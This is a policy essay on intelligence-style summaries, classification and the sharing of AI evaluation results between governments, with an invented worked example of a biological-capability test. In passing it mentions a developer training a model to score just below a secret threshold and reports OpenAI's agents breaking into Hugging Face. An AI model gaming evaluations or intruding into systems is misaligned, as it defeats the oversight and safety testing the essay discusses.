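The white paper began in May 2002 as a separate project requested by a White House committee. Its summary was weak, so staff replaced it with declassified key judgements from the new Estimate, partly to keep the two documents consistent. The official in charge had told the drafter to avoid the word "we" because he did not know whether the paper would appear under the agencies' name. He told the committee that his reasons were purely stylistic, and that he thought the heading "key judgments" made the status of the contents clear.

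But removing "we judge that" from the front of a sentence turns a judgment into a statement of fact. The agencies knew how to express doubt without "we". Their 1998 white paper on Iraq used the word only once and relied on phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

Officials gave a security reason for not naming the agencies that disagreed about the tubes. They said that if Iraq learned an American agency thought the tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story. This is not very convincing, because the white paper disclosed that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, and Iraq could have taken its cover story from that. Without the agencies' names, the public could not tell that the doubters included the government's own nuclear experts.

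The word "most" was also misleading, even in the classified version. Four of the agencies analysed intelligence from every kind of source, and they split evenly on the tubes. The majority came from adding two agencies that mainly collected intercepted messages and images.

The Estimate discussed attacks on the United States in a passage about when Iraq might use its weapons. It said Iraq would attempt such attacks if it feared an imminent threat to the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge. Officials left the question of when Iraq might use its weapons out of the white paper, partly because they had low confidence in their judgements and did not want to show Saddam Hussein what they thought he was thinking. The words added about the homeland therefore raised the possibility of an attack without saying when Iraq might attempt one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were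 Made to CIA Document*, a committee aide said the two senior officials who were asked did not know who had added the words.

Most of the changes made the threat look larger. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, told reporters that all of them did. He was nearly right, but the white paper also dropped the Estimate's claim that the tubes were "compelling evidence" of a nuclear programme, which slightly weakened that passage. If the editors had only been simplifying, their changes should have made the threat look smaller about as often as larger.

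Even a faithful public summary of the Estimate's key judgements would have misled people, because the key judgements had already left out some of the doubt. They stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and a CIA analyst told the committee that "we assess" should have appeared there as well. A State Department analyst said that the key judgements did not properly reflect the pages behind them, although many readers read nothing else. An editor should work from the full report and its evidence, never from the executive summary alone.

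### Stating likelihood and confidence

The National Intelligence University traces the modern rules partly to the Iraq Estimate. In 2004 Congress required regular checks on whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, issued common standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments.

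Directive 203 gives analysts a fixed vocabulary for how likely something is:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

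If the panel thinks there is a 70% chance that the model would help a novice past a critical step, every version of its report should call this "likely". If an editor changed the wording to "may", the public could not tell whether the panel meant 70% or 7%.

An analyst's confidence in a judgment depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are, not on how likely the event is. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times can be highly confident that it has an even chance of landing heads, while someone who has never seen the coin might give the same odds with low confidence. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

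Analysts must also separate information from assumptions and judgements, explain why they are uncertain, consider plausible alternatives and note significant disagreements between agencies. Where appropriate, they should say what new evidence would change their minds. If a judgement differs from one in an earlier report, they must say so.

The directive's main weakness is that it does not define high, moderate or low confidence. The university found that agencies use the terms inconsistently as a result. A developer that borrows the system should define each level. "Moderate", for example, might mean that two teams with separate answer keys reached the same conclusion but the panel still had doubts about the marking.

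### Tearlines

Intelligence agencies often write a shareable version of a report alongside the secret one. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, issued in September 2012 as Directive 209 of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines a tearline as a portion of a report that gives the substance without revealing sensitive sources, methods or operations. The tearline has fewer restrictions than the full report and, where possible, a lower classification. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* page still listed the directive in April 2026.

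The agency that produced the report writes the tearline or approves its wording. If the report contains information about a threat and recipients need permission to pass it on (originator control), the agency must normally send a tearline with it. Without one, a police force might never hear about a threat that an intelligence agency had already shared with another part of the government.

For other reports, another agency can request a tearline and suggest wording to suit its purpose. The originator should normally reply within seven days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. It must explain any refusal, and the requester can appeal to the head of the agency. Disputes that the agencies cannot settle can go to the Director of National Intelligence.

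A tearline's facts and judgements must be consistent with the original report. For unchecked reports of threats inside the United States, the tearline must also describe the source's credibility. If the agency later revises its assessment of the source, it must tell everyone who received a tearline from that report.

National Intelligence Estimates are exempt from the automatic requirement, so an Estimate like the one on Iraq would still not need a tearline unless somebody asked for one. This is unfortunate, because Estimates cover the questions where a public summary can matter most.

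Tearlines suit intelligence because the sensitive part is often how an agency learned something. An agency can warn a port's managers of a planned attack without naming its informant. But an answer about a critical step in making a weapon is dangerous in itself, and removing an expert's name would not make it safer. A developer can therefore write a tearline that reports a finding, such as how often the model answered correctly, but not one that gives the answers.

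An evaluator should write the releasable version at the same time as the full report. If testing shows that a model already on sale gives dangerous help, other developers may need a warning within a day, and the people who ran the test are best placed to write one that is safe and accurate.

### The origins of COVID-19

In August 2021 the intelligence agencies finished a 90-day review of where COVID-19 came from. ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* shows that they did not agree. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that the first infection most likely came from an animal. One agency thought, with moderate confidence, that it most likely came from a laboratory incident. Analysts at three others could not settle on either explanation.

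The summary attributes the split mainly to agencies weighing intelligence reports and scientific papers differently, and to gaps in both. It also identifies evidence that might change the assessment, such as information linking the earliest cases to a particular place or to exposure at work. All of this fits on little more than a page, so even a short public version has room to include dissent.

The summary combines confidence and likelihood in single sentences, which Directive 203 forbids. It also gives the number of agencies on each side but not their names, so readers cannot judge which had the most relevant expertise. Since the agencies have no common definition of confidence, one agency's "moderate" may not be much stronger than another's "low".

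Even so, readers of this summary knew that the question was open. Two months later, on 29 October, ODNI (2021) released a declassified version of the assessment itself, so readers could check the summary against it. An editor who expects readers to see a fuller version has good reason to write the summary carefully.

### One result in three versions

Return to the case in which the developer and the British institute got different scores from the same model. Suppose an agency commissioned the test, so that the example guide applies. All the figures are invented, and the letters stand in for real methods. The restricted version, marked Secret, might read:

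> Two teams each put the 100 biological questions to the model once. It answered 57 correctly for the developer and 70 for the British institute. Up to five marks in each run may be wrong. Twenty biology graduates with internet access but no AI model answered five questions each and got 34 right in total. Seven of the institute's 13 extra marks came from critical steps 7 and 12, where the model got nine out of ten with the institute's method B and two out of ten with the developer's method A. The threshold for stronger safeguards is 60. Two panel members judged that the model had exceeded it. The third, a specialist in test design, thought the result was inconclusive because the institute's graders had accepted some incomplete answers. The developer will add stronger safeguards before release.

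The partner version, marked Confidential, is for people who need to compare safeguards or improve them. (Whether a foreign partner can have it is a separate decision.) It keeps the threshold and changes only the sentence about the two steps:

> Seven of the institute's 13 extra marks came from two critical steps, where its way of prompting the model worked much better.

The public version omits the threshold and everything about individual steps:

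> The developer and a British institute each asked the model the same 100 biological questions once, using different prompting methods. The model answered 57 correctly for the developer and 70 for the institute. Up to five answers in each run may have been graded incorrectly. Twenty biology graduates with internet access but no AI model answered five questions each, and 34 of their 100 answers were correct. Two of the three members of an outside panel judged that the model needs stronger safeguards. The third, a specialist in test design, considered the result inconclusive because the institute's graders had accepted some incomplete answers. The developer will add stronger safeguards before release. This summary leaves out the questions, the results for each step, the prompting methods and the threshold for stronger safeguards.

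The public can still see how many times each team tested the model, how people performed without it, how reliable the marks are, who disagreed and what the developer decided. The graduates' score is particularly useful because, if they had got 55 right, a model that got 57 would have offered little more than an internet search.

A shorter summary might read, "The model answered 57 of 100 questions correctly, and the developer has strengthened its safeguards." This would be true once the safeguards are in place, but it omits the higher score. The developer would therefore appear cautious about a mediocre result, when most of the panel thought the model had passed the threshold.

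An attentive reader of the full public version could guess that the threshold lies between 53 and 65. If it were 52 or lower, the developer's score of 57 would still have reached it after losing five doubtful marks, and the dissenter would have had little reason to call the result inconclusive. If it were above 65, the institute's 70 might have fallen short after the same deduction.

The agency could make that guess useless by replacing the threshold before it publishes, although later results would be harder to compare with this one. Replacing the threshold would be much better than cutting the dissent or the margin of error.

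### A checklist for readers

Someone who has only the public version can still ask:

- Who wrote it, and has anyone independent compared it with the full report?
- Does it say what kinds of information are missing?
- How many trials did the testers run, and how many of the marks might be wrong?
- How did people without the model perform on the same questions?
- Are judgements clearly marked as judgements? A flat statement deserves suspicion if the evidence for it can only be indirect.
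- Do words such as "likely" have a stated meaning, and is there a separate account of how good the evidence is?
- If "most experts" agree, how many disagree, what do they specialise in, and why do they disagree?
- Did the dissenters approve the description of their own view?
- What new evidence would change the conclusion?
- Does the decision fit the result? If a company calls a score reassuring and then adds its strictest safeguards, the summary probably leaves out something important.
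- When will a fuller version appear, and who will tell readers if the authors find a mistake before then?

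## Sharing evaluation results between governments

A friendly government deciding whether to use a new model in its power grid may need more than the public summary of the evaluation results. If the rest is classified, the two governments usually need a security agreement before either can send it. The general security agreement between Britain and the United States dates from 14 April 1961, according to a later treaty published by the UK government, and has an annex on industrial security.

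### What a security agreement contains

A general security agreement sets the rules for protecting secrets that one government shares with another, but it does not oblige either to share anything.

The two countries first have to match their secrecy levels. The UK government's *UK Hungary Agreement Protection Classified Information* (2026) pairs UK TOP SECRET with the Hungarian "Szigorúan titkos!" and UK SECRET with "Titkos!". The next Hungarian level down, "Bizalmas!", has no British equivalent, because Britain abolished its Confidential level in 2014. British officials generally protect an ally's Confidential material as Secret. The example suite's guide makes expert answers Secret on the five critical steps and Confidential on the other 15. Britain would probably treat all 100 answers as Secret, so the British institute could not give the 75 Confidential ones to staff with lighter vetting.

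Governments also recognise each other's clearances. Under Britain's published agreement with France, each country accepts clearances issued by the other, though readers still need a reason to see the material. If Britain and the United States had similar terms, a British biologist who could never get an American clearance could read an American secret in London using a British clearance.

Outlook India's *Open Sesame?* lists what the United States asks for in such agreements. The recipient must protect a secret as well as the sender does, report any possible leak and let the sender's security experts visit. Classified information must also go from government to government. If an agency had commissioned the suite and classified it, the developer could not email it directly to the British institute.

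The recipient can use the information only for agreed purposes. If an agency sent an institute its questions for testing models, the institute would need permission to train a safety filter on them. The institute also could not lower their secrecy level on its own. An agreement available on IPEX, a document exchange for European parliaments, forbids the recipient to downgrade or declassify anything without the provider's written consent.

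Originator control bars a recipient from passing information on without the consent of the body that produced it, and it matters most when a third country wants the information. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes an agreement that requires prior written approval before the recipient releases anything to a third country's government, companies or citizens. The *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations* (1990), a Dutch defence arrangement published on Overheid.nl, applies a similar ban even to the recipient's own officials and contractors if they hold a third country's citizenship. A rule like that could stop a German working at the British institute from seeing shared evaluation results.

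Originator control makes governments more willing to share because they do not have to guess where a file will end up. But it also allows a cautious, slow or embarrassed originator to delay a warning that a third country urgently needs.

### How Britain lost American nuclear secrets and got them back

British scientists concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible, and their report helped persuade American officials to pursue one seriously. Once the American project had overtaken the British one, its managers began to restrict what they shared with Britain. Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation at Quebec in August 1943, and a British team went to Los Alamos. Under the Quebec agreement, neither country could give atomic information to third parties without the other's consent.

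The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the arrangement by barring American officials from giving Restricted Data to any other country. The Quebec agreement was secret, and most members of Congress did not know about it when they voted. Churchill later said that Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, had told him there would have been no such Act if McMahon had seen the agreement. Churchill had an obvious interest in that version, but the secrecy did keep most of Congress from considering a promise made to an ally.

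British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb anyway, and several veterans of Los Alamos worked on it. Talks about renewing cooperation broke down in 1950 after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, the spy on the wartime British team. Britain tested its first atomic bomb off Western Australia in October 1952 and successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

Congress relaxed the law slightly in 1954. In 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with an ally that had made substantial progress of its own. Only Britain qualified, and it signed the Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States on 3 July 1958.

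Article I of the agreement, in the consolidated text from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), commits each side to exchange information as long as both make "substantial and material contributions" to their common defence and the originating country judges that the exchange poses no unreasonable risk. If any of the ten nuclear questions were Restricted Data, the United States could share it with Britain only under an agreement of this kind, and officials would first have to decide that testing a chatbot served the agreement's defence purposes.

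NonPro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) uses government records to show that cooperation fluctuated after 1958. The provisions on transferring nuclear material and equipment needed periodic renewal, most recently every ten years. An amendment signed on 25 July 2024 removed their end date, as IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) explains. It took effect that November, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *USA* (2025). In RUSI's *US and UK plan indefinite extension of nuclear weapons co-operation pact* (2024), the defence analyst Malcolm Chalmers welcomed the change because a future American administration could not use a renewal as leverage. An administration could still refuse a particular exchange as too risky.

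The American refusal to share in 1946 at most delayed a British bomb, and both countries paid for work that one had already done. Fuchs's spying showed that American officials had reason to worry about British security, but he had passed on his Los Alamos secrets before Congress acted. If cooperation had continued, Britain might have built a bomb sooner, or it might have been content to rely on American ones.

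The terms for resuming the exchange are more troubling as a precedent. Congress reopened it to an ally that had proved it could build the weapon alone, which rewarded Britain for the proliferation that secrecy was supposed to prevent. Britain can't easily repeat this with AI, because it has no major frontier developer. The best thing it can offer instead is skill at testing models that others build.

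### The AUKUS exemption

Australia, Britain and the United States formed the AUKUS defence partnership in 2021. Since September 2024, an exemption in the American arms-export rules has let approved organisations in the three countries exchange many military items and technical data without a licence for each transfer. The State Department checks the participants in advance and keeps a list of technologies that still need a licence.

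This is a better model for AI testing than the 1958 agreement because an institute could join without first building a rival to the system it wants to study. It also suits a stable group of testers who will need to exchange files at short notice. In its present form, it would not help with the most sensitive biological questions because it excludes biological agents.

AUKUS membership does not entitle a country to everything its partners know. Submarine propulsion has its own agreement, the UK government's *UK Australia USA Agreement Exchange Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2024), under which each party "may" communicate information, whereas the 1958 agreement uses the word "will". The text in PLuS Alliance's *Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information Agreement* (2022) also bars the partners from passing information to anyone who is not a national of one of the three countries.

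### Cooperation between the AI institutes

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in April 2024 to develop safety tests together through their new AI safety institutes. Anthropic's Jack Clark says the British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In August, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that were not legally binding. Late that year the two institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

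The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

A wider network of institutes began work in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain has coordinated it since December 2025. A British minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) said it had ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Singapore and Kenya, and that its purpose was to advance the science of evaluation. Such a group can agree on how to run and report a test, but it would be a poor way to share answer keys, because ten members form 45 pairs and each pair might need its own security agreement.

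Britain has also been making bilateral arrangements. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries promise to share information on frontier risks and to explore coordinated evaluations. In November, British and Norwegian ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* that they would explore exchanging knowledge of what advanced models can do. Both are statements of intent, and much of what Britain knows comes from American models.

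Access to those models became uncertain in 2026. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the British institute had been one of a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had placed export controls on both models. According to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, the government told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to them. The models were unavailable for 19 days, by De Mooy's count.

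Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the British institute. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

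On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

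### Does the American framework forbid foreign access?

Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (13 October), asks whether the unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 rules out sharing models with other governments. Nobody outside the process can answer this from the framework's text, but the order and the events of 2026 offer some clues.

The order itself contains no such ban. Its voluntary scheme gives the American government access before a developer's "other trusted partners", so the British institute would get access after the American government if it counts as one of them. The official who defended the September request when speaking to Politico described a similar sequence, in which Washington reviews each new model and secures American systems before partners get access (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI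 models*). The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so if the policy already applied, it cannot have been a complete ban.

A voluntary scheme may still be hard to refuse. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the June export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer. Two weeks after they took effect, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner is a firm critic of the administration, and the timing does not prove that OpenAI acted from fear. But after seeing a competitor lose its foreign customers overnight, a company has good reason to treat a request about British testers as an instruction.

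Most plausibly, no public rule stops a developer from sharing a model with Britain, but the administration can stop it at any time by asking. The October reversal withdrew one such request, and the administration can still make others. The reversal also concerned Britain, and there is no public sign that Canada or Norway would be treated the same way.

The American reason for going first is fair for cyber capabilities. A model that finds security flaws is less dangerous once the flaws are fixed, and every extra tester adds another place the model could leak from. But allies have systems to fix too. Narayan said that frontier AI had helped two British government pilots find and address more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, and that the government's monitoring service had cut the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). At that speed, even two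 weeks of early access would be useful. The American concern therefore justifies only a short delay with a fixed end. The US government could publish that limit and the names of eligible institutes without revealing anything about its benchmark.

### When a third government asks for the result

Suppose an American agency commissions the 100 biological questions and sends them to the British institute under the security agreement. The institute runs them on an American company's unreleased model, under a contract with the company. Norway hears about the test and asks what happened.

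The example guide and the usual agreement terms suggest the following answers:

| Item | Whose consent Britain needs | What Britain can share without it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answer key | The American agency, because the full set reveals the Secret list of steps and many answers are secret themselves | That the test exists and concerns biological weapons |
| Transcripts | The agency, because they repeat its questions and may contain secret answers; the company, if its contract covers outputs | Nothing |
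| Total score | The company, if its contract covers results; not the agency, because the guide leaves the total unclassified | A score from Britain's own questions on a model already on sale |
| Conclusion | The agency, if the wording reveals a critical step, a method or the threshold; the company, if it reveals confidential details of the model | Britain's own judgement, drawn from its own tests and public information |

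Export control also applies. Sending American technology on from Britain to Norway can require an American licence, just as the original transfer to Britain could. Norway, like Britain, belongs to the Australia Group, so any answers that would need a licence for Britain would also need one for Norway.

The transcripts are the hardest item because it is unclear who originated them. The questions are American and the model belongs to an American company, but a British team produced the text on British computers. Under the UK government's *UK Belgium Agreement Protection Classified Information* (2023), the originating party's law determines the classification level of jointly generated information, which helps only if everyone agrees who the originating party is. An American policy document of 1948–50, published by the US State Department, was broader in that Britain was to seek American consent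 before releasing either purely American information or information of joint origin.

The agency, the institute and the company should agree before the test on a short annex that names an originator for each item. They should also agree on how to handle requests from other governments. If the agency, the company and the export authorities each take ten working days to reply, Norway waits six weeks when Britain asks them one after another and two weeks when Britain asks them all at once.

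Even two weeks is too long if the model is already on sale and gives dangerous help. The annex should therefore include an approved tearline that Britain could send to named allies within a day, such as "the model gave expert-level help with biological weapons, and we advise restricting access". Britain should also give the same short reply to every routine request while a test is under way, so that a refusal reveals nothing.

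Britain has the most freedom to share tests it designs itself, since no American agency has to approve the release of the questions. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to attack. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both breached the network, the latter in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The institute also said that there were no human defenders, the models' usual safeguards were off, and the result was "a floor, not a ceiling". All of this was public, so Norway could read it without requesting access.

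## Finding and limiting excessive secrecy

The British institute published its Zero Energy results, but by November its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was no longer publishing assessments of models. Some of what it held back may need protection. However, agencies are much better at catching leaks than needless secrets, because usually only the people keeping a secret are in a position to notice that it is needless.

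Overclassification means making information secret when it fails the legal tests, setting its classification level too high, or keeping it secret for too long. Secrecy creep is the gradual spread of a restriction beyond its original purpose. The Defense Department's June proposal to exempt controlled unclassified information (CUI) from the Freedom of Information Act may be a current example, and the campaign group EPIC (2026) objects to it. A CUI marking is not currently a reason to refuse a request for a document, but it could become one under the proposal.

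### Why officials withhold too much

An official who releases a real secret can lose a clearance or a job, or go to prison, while one who withholds a harmless page usually faces no penalty. The Obama order lets agencies punish people for classifying information improperly, but agencies almost never do.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that a transcript contains something dangerous. Releasing it carries a small risk of ending the reviewer's career, while withholding it does the reviewer no harm, though ten outside researchers might each lose a week of work. A sensible reviewer will withhold the transcript, even if release would be better for everyone else.

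After an official classifies information, staff copy the marking into new documents that use it, which is called derivative classification. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) counted about 58,000 original classification decisions in the 2017 fiscal year and about 49 million derivative ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one, compared with about 13 to one in 1991. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because agencies changed how they counted electronic documents. But one mistaken original decision can still affect many documents, and if nobody gave it an early end date, the copies may stay secret for years.

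The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported on these habits in 1997. Moynihan compared secrecy to regulation. He argued that officials tend to overregulate in other fields too, but that with secrecy the public cannot see how much regulation there is or what it covers.

### Guesses and measured rates

The most quoted figures on overclassification are guesses by people who knew the system well, and none is based on a count. The Moynihan Commission repeated an estimate by Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, that only about 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department security official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said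 three-quarters of the classified material he had read was overclassified.

In 2006, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) audited records that agencies had removed from the open shelves of the National Archives, after historians noticed the removals. It examined 1,353 of more than 25,000 withdrawn records and judged that 24% of the sample clearly should not have been secret and another 12% were questionable. This is much better evidence than a guess, but the records were old and had already been public, and mistakes were probably more common among them than usual.

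In 2013, the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed a sample of the department's recent classified documents and found many faulty markings and confusion about the rules, but no sign of widespread misclassification. Kean, by contrast, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified.

Appeals give the highest measured rates of excessive secrecy. The interagency panel that hears declassification appeals has released additional text in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the documents it has decided since 1996. However, people appeal when they expect to win, and a document that was rightly kept secret in 1975 may be harmless by the time the panel reads it. If an agency has 1,000 secret documents, requesters appeal 30 of them, and the panel releases more text from 21, the reversal rate is 70%, even though the agency might have been right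 about the other 979.

These figures show that needless secrecy is common enough to be worth looking for, and that its frequency varies widely between collections. None of them is a rate for the whole government.

### The testing centre stops publishing

On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none.

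Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that by 11 May an error message had replaced the announcement, and Reuters could get no explanation. In June a *Wall Street Journal* story, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, said that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement. It also said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Both claims come from unnamed sources. The White House neither confirmed nor denied them. Its reply praised Cairncross and said that the whole administration was working closely together.

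The same people described a struggle over who should evaluate models. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to take influence from CAISI. If they were right, the motive had little to do with protecting information, but the newspaper's sources may have been promoting their own side.

The centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), did help to write guidance in October on incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But as of 8 November it still had no permanent head and was not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials said that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White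 House office.

The halt looks like secrecy creep. It was supposed to last only while the government implemented the order, and the White House had finished the order's main framework by the start of August. Three months later the centre had not resumed publishing. Because an instruction to stop publishing doesn't classify anything, it needs no secrecy level, stated harm or end date, and staff have no marking to challenge. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

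### The lawsuit over the framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework for reviewing models was complete but declined to describe it. The order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official said the administration was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. No official is known to have come closer to saying that the framework was not secret by law.

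The White House showed it to invited companies the next day, and some of its contents leaked almost at once. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework from four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) also asks who takes part, on what terms and under what legal authority, but expressly does not ask for the classified benchmark or thresholds.

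The White House science office released the first 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of two people in the conversation. The group then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

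On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office replied for all four agencies. They withheld all 30 records they had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a little-known news site, describes the letter and the accompanying index:

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity information-sharing law; privileged government communications |
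| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the same law; confidential business information |

The national security ground is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The D.C. Circuit (2025) explained in another case that an agency can use this exemption for information that meets the executive order's criteria and that officials have properly classified. The framework may have been classified all along and the official was speaking loosely, or officials may have classified it later. The Obama order allows classification even after someone has requested a document, as long as the government has not properly released the information. A senior official must direct the decision and consider each document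 separately. The court could ask who classified the framework and when.

The letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. This phrase matches none of the order's three levels, so it does not show which level officials chose, if any.

The agencies also said they could not reasonably separate out any passage for release. This is hard to believe of the framework, because it carries out an order whose main terms are public, and it very probably repeats some of them.

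Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it had reviewed by 6 November.

### The arguments over the framework

The White House declined to tell Axios why it was keeping the framework private, so most of its case for secrecy has to be inferred from the October letter and the nature of the tests. An adversary who learned what the agencies can detect would also learn what they might miss, and could choose a method that the tests do not cover. A developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, which is why the example guide classifies its threshold as Confidential.

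The government's best argument for secrecy concerns the 28 messages. It says it derived the lists of trusted partners from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. Because the scheme is voluntary, companies may stop submitting such lists if the government publishes them. Thieves could also use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model to work out where to steal it.

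Testers also hide questions to keep later models from training on them. Scale AI did this with DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark it developed with the American centre and announced in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale still published overall results. Models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67% correctly.

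Critics of the framework's secrecy come from several political camps. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Companies that were not briefed on the framework may also decline to join because they know too little about it.

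Five Democratic senators argued that customers may switch to Chinese models if Washington can cut off a model through a process that nobody understands. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that they asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. Their request suggests a compromise for the framework itself, which could take the same form.

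The complaint also raises a safety problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, outside researchers began working on ways to prevent similar attacks. They are the people most likely to notice if the government's review doesn't test for that kind of behaviour, but they cannot find out whether it does.

The government's argument about detection is convincing for the benchmark and the threshold, but Protect Democracy did not ask for those. An attacker would learn almost nothing from how a company applies for review, how long it waits and who decides. Officials can redact any sensitive number or test method in the seven-page framework. They should withhold most of the customer information and publish most of the rest, including the legal basis.

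### How the usual remedies have worked

Written reasons are useful even when they accompany a refusal. A Vaughn index, named after a 1973 court case, must justify each withholding. The October index gave the framework's length and exact date, and it showed that the only record the agencies cited for their legal authority was a draft order. But officials can meet this duty with stock phrases, which are hard to tell from good reasons without seeing the record.

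Expiry dates can end secrecy without anyone having to complain. President Clinton's 1995 order required most classified records of lasting historical value to be declassified automatically after 25 years, and agencies have since released more than a billion pages. But agencies also won exemptions, and they still review many records by hand before release. A 25-year limit is also too long to help someone studying an AI model that may be obsolete in a year. Evaluation material needs expiry dates measured in months, and an instruction to stop publishing needs an expiry date too.

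Challenges by people with access to the material have achieved much less. When ISOO published the figures, they typically made hundreds of formal challenges a year, compared with tens of millions of derivative classification decisions. The order forbids retribution, but an employee who makes a challenge still has to tell colleagues they were wrong, for no personal gain. Challenges are also easier to make with the document in hand, and even the companies included in the framework discussions were relying largely on memory of what it said, according to a September Axios *Scoop* (2026).

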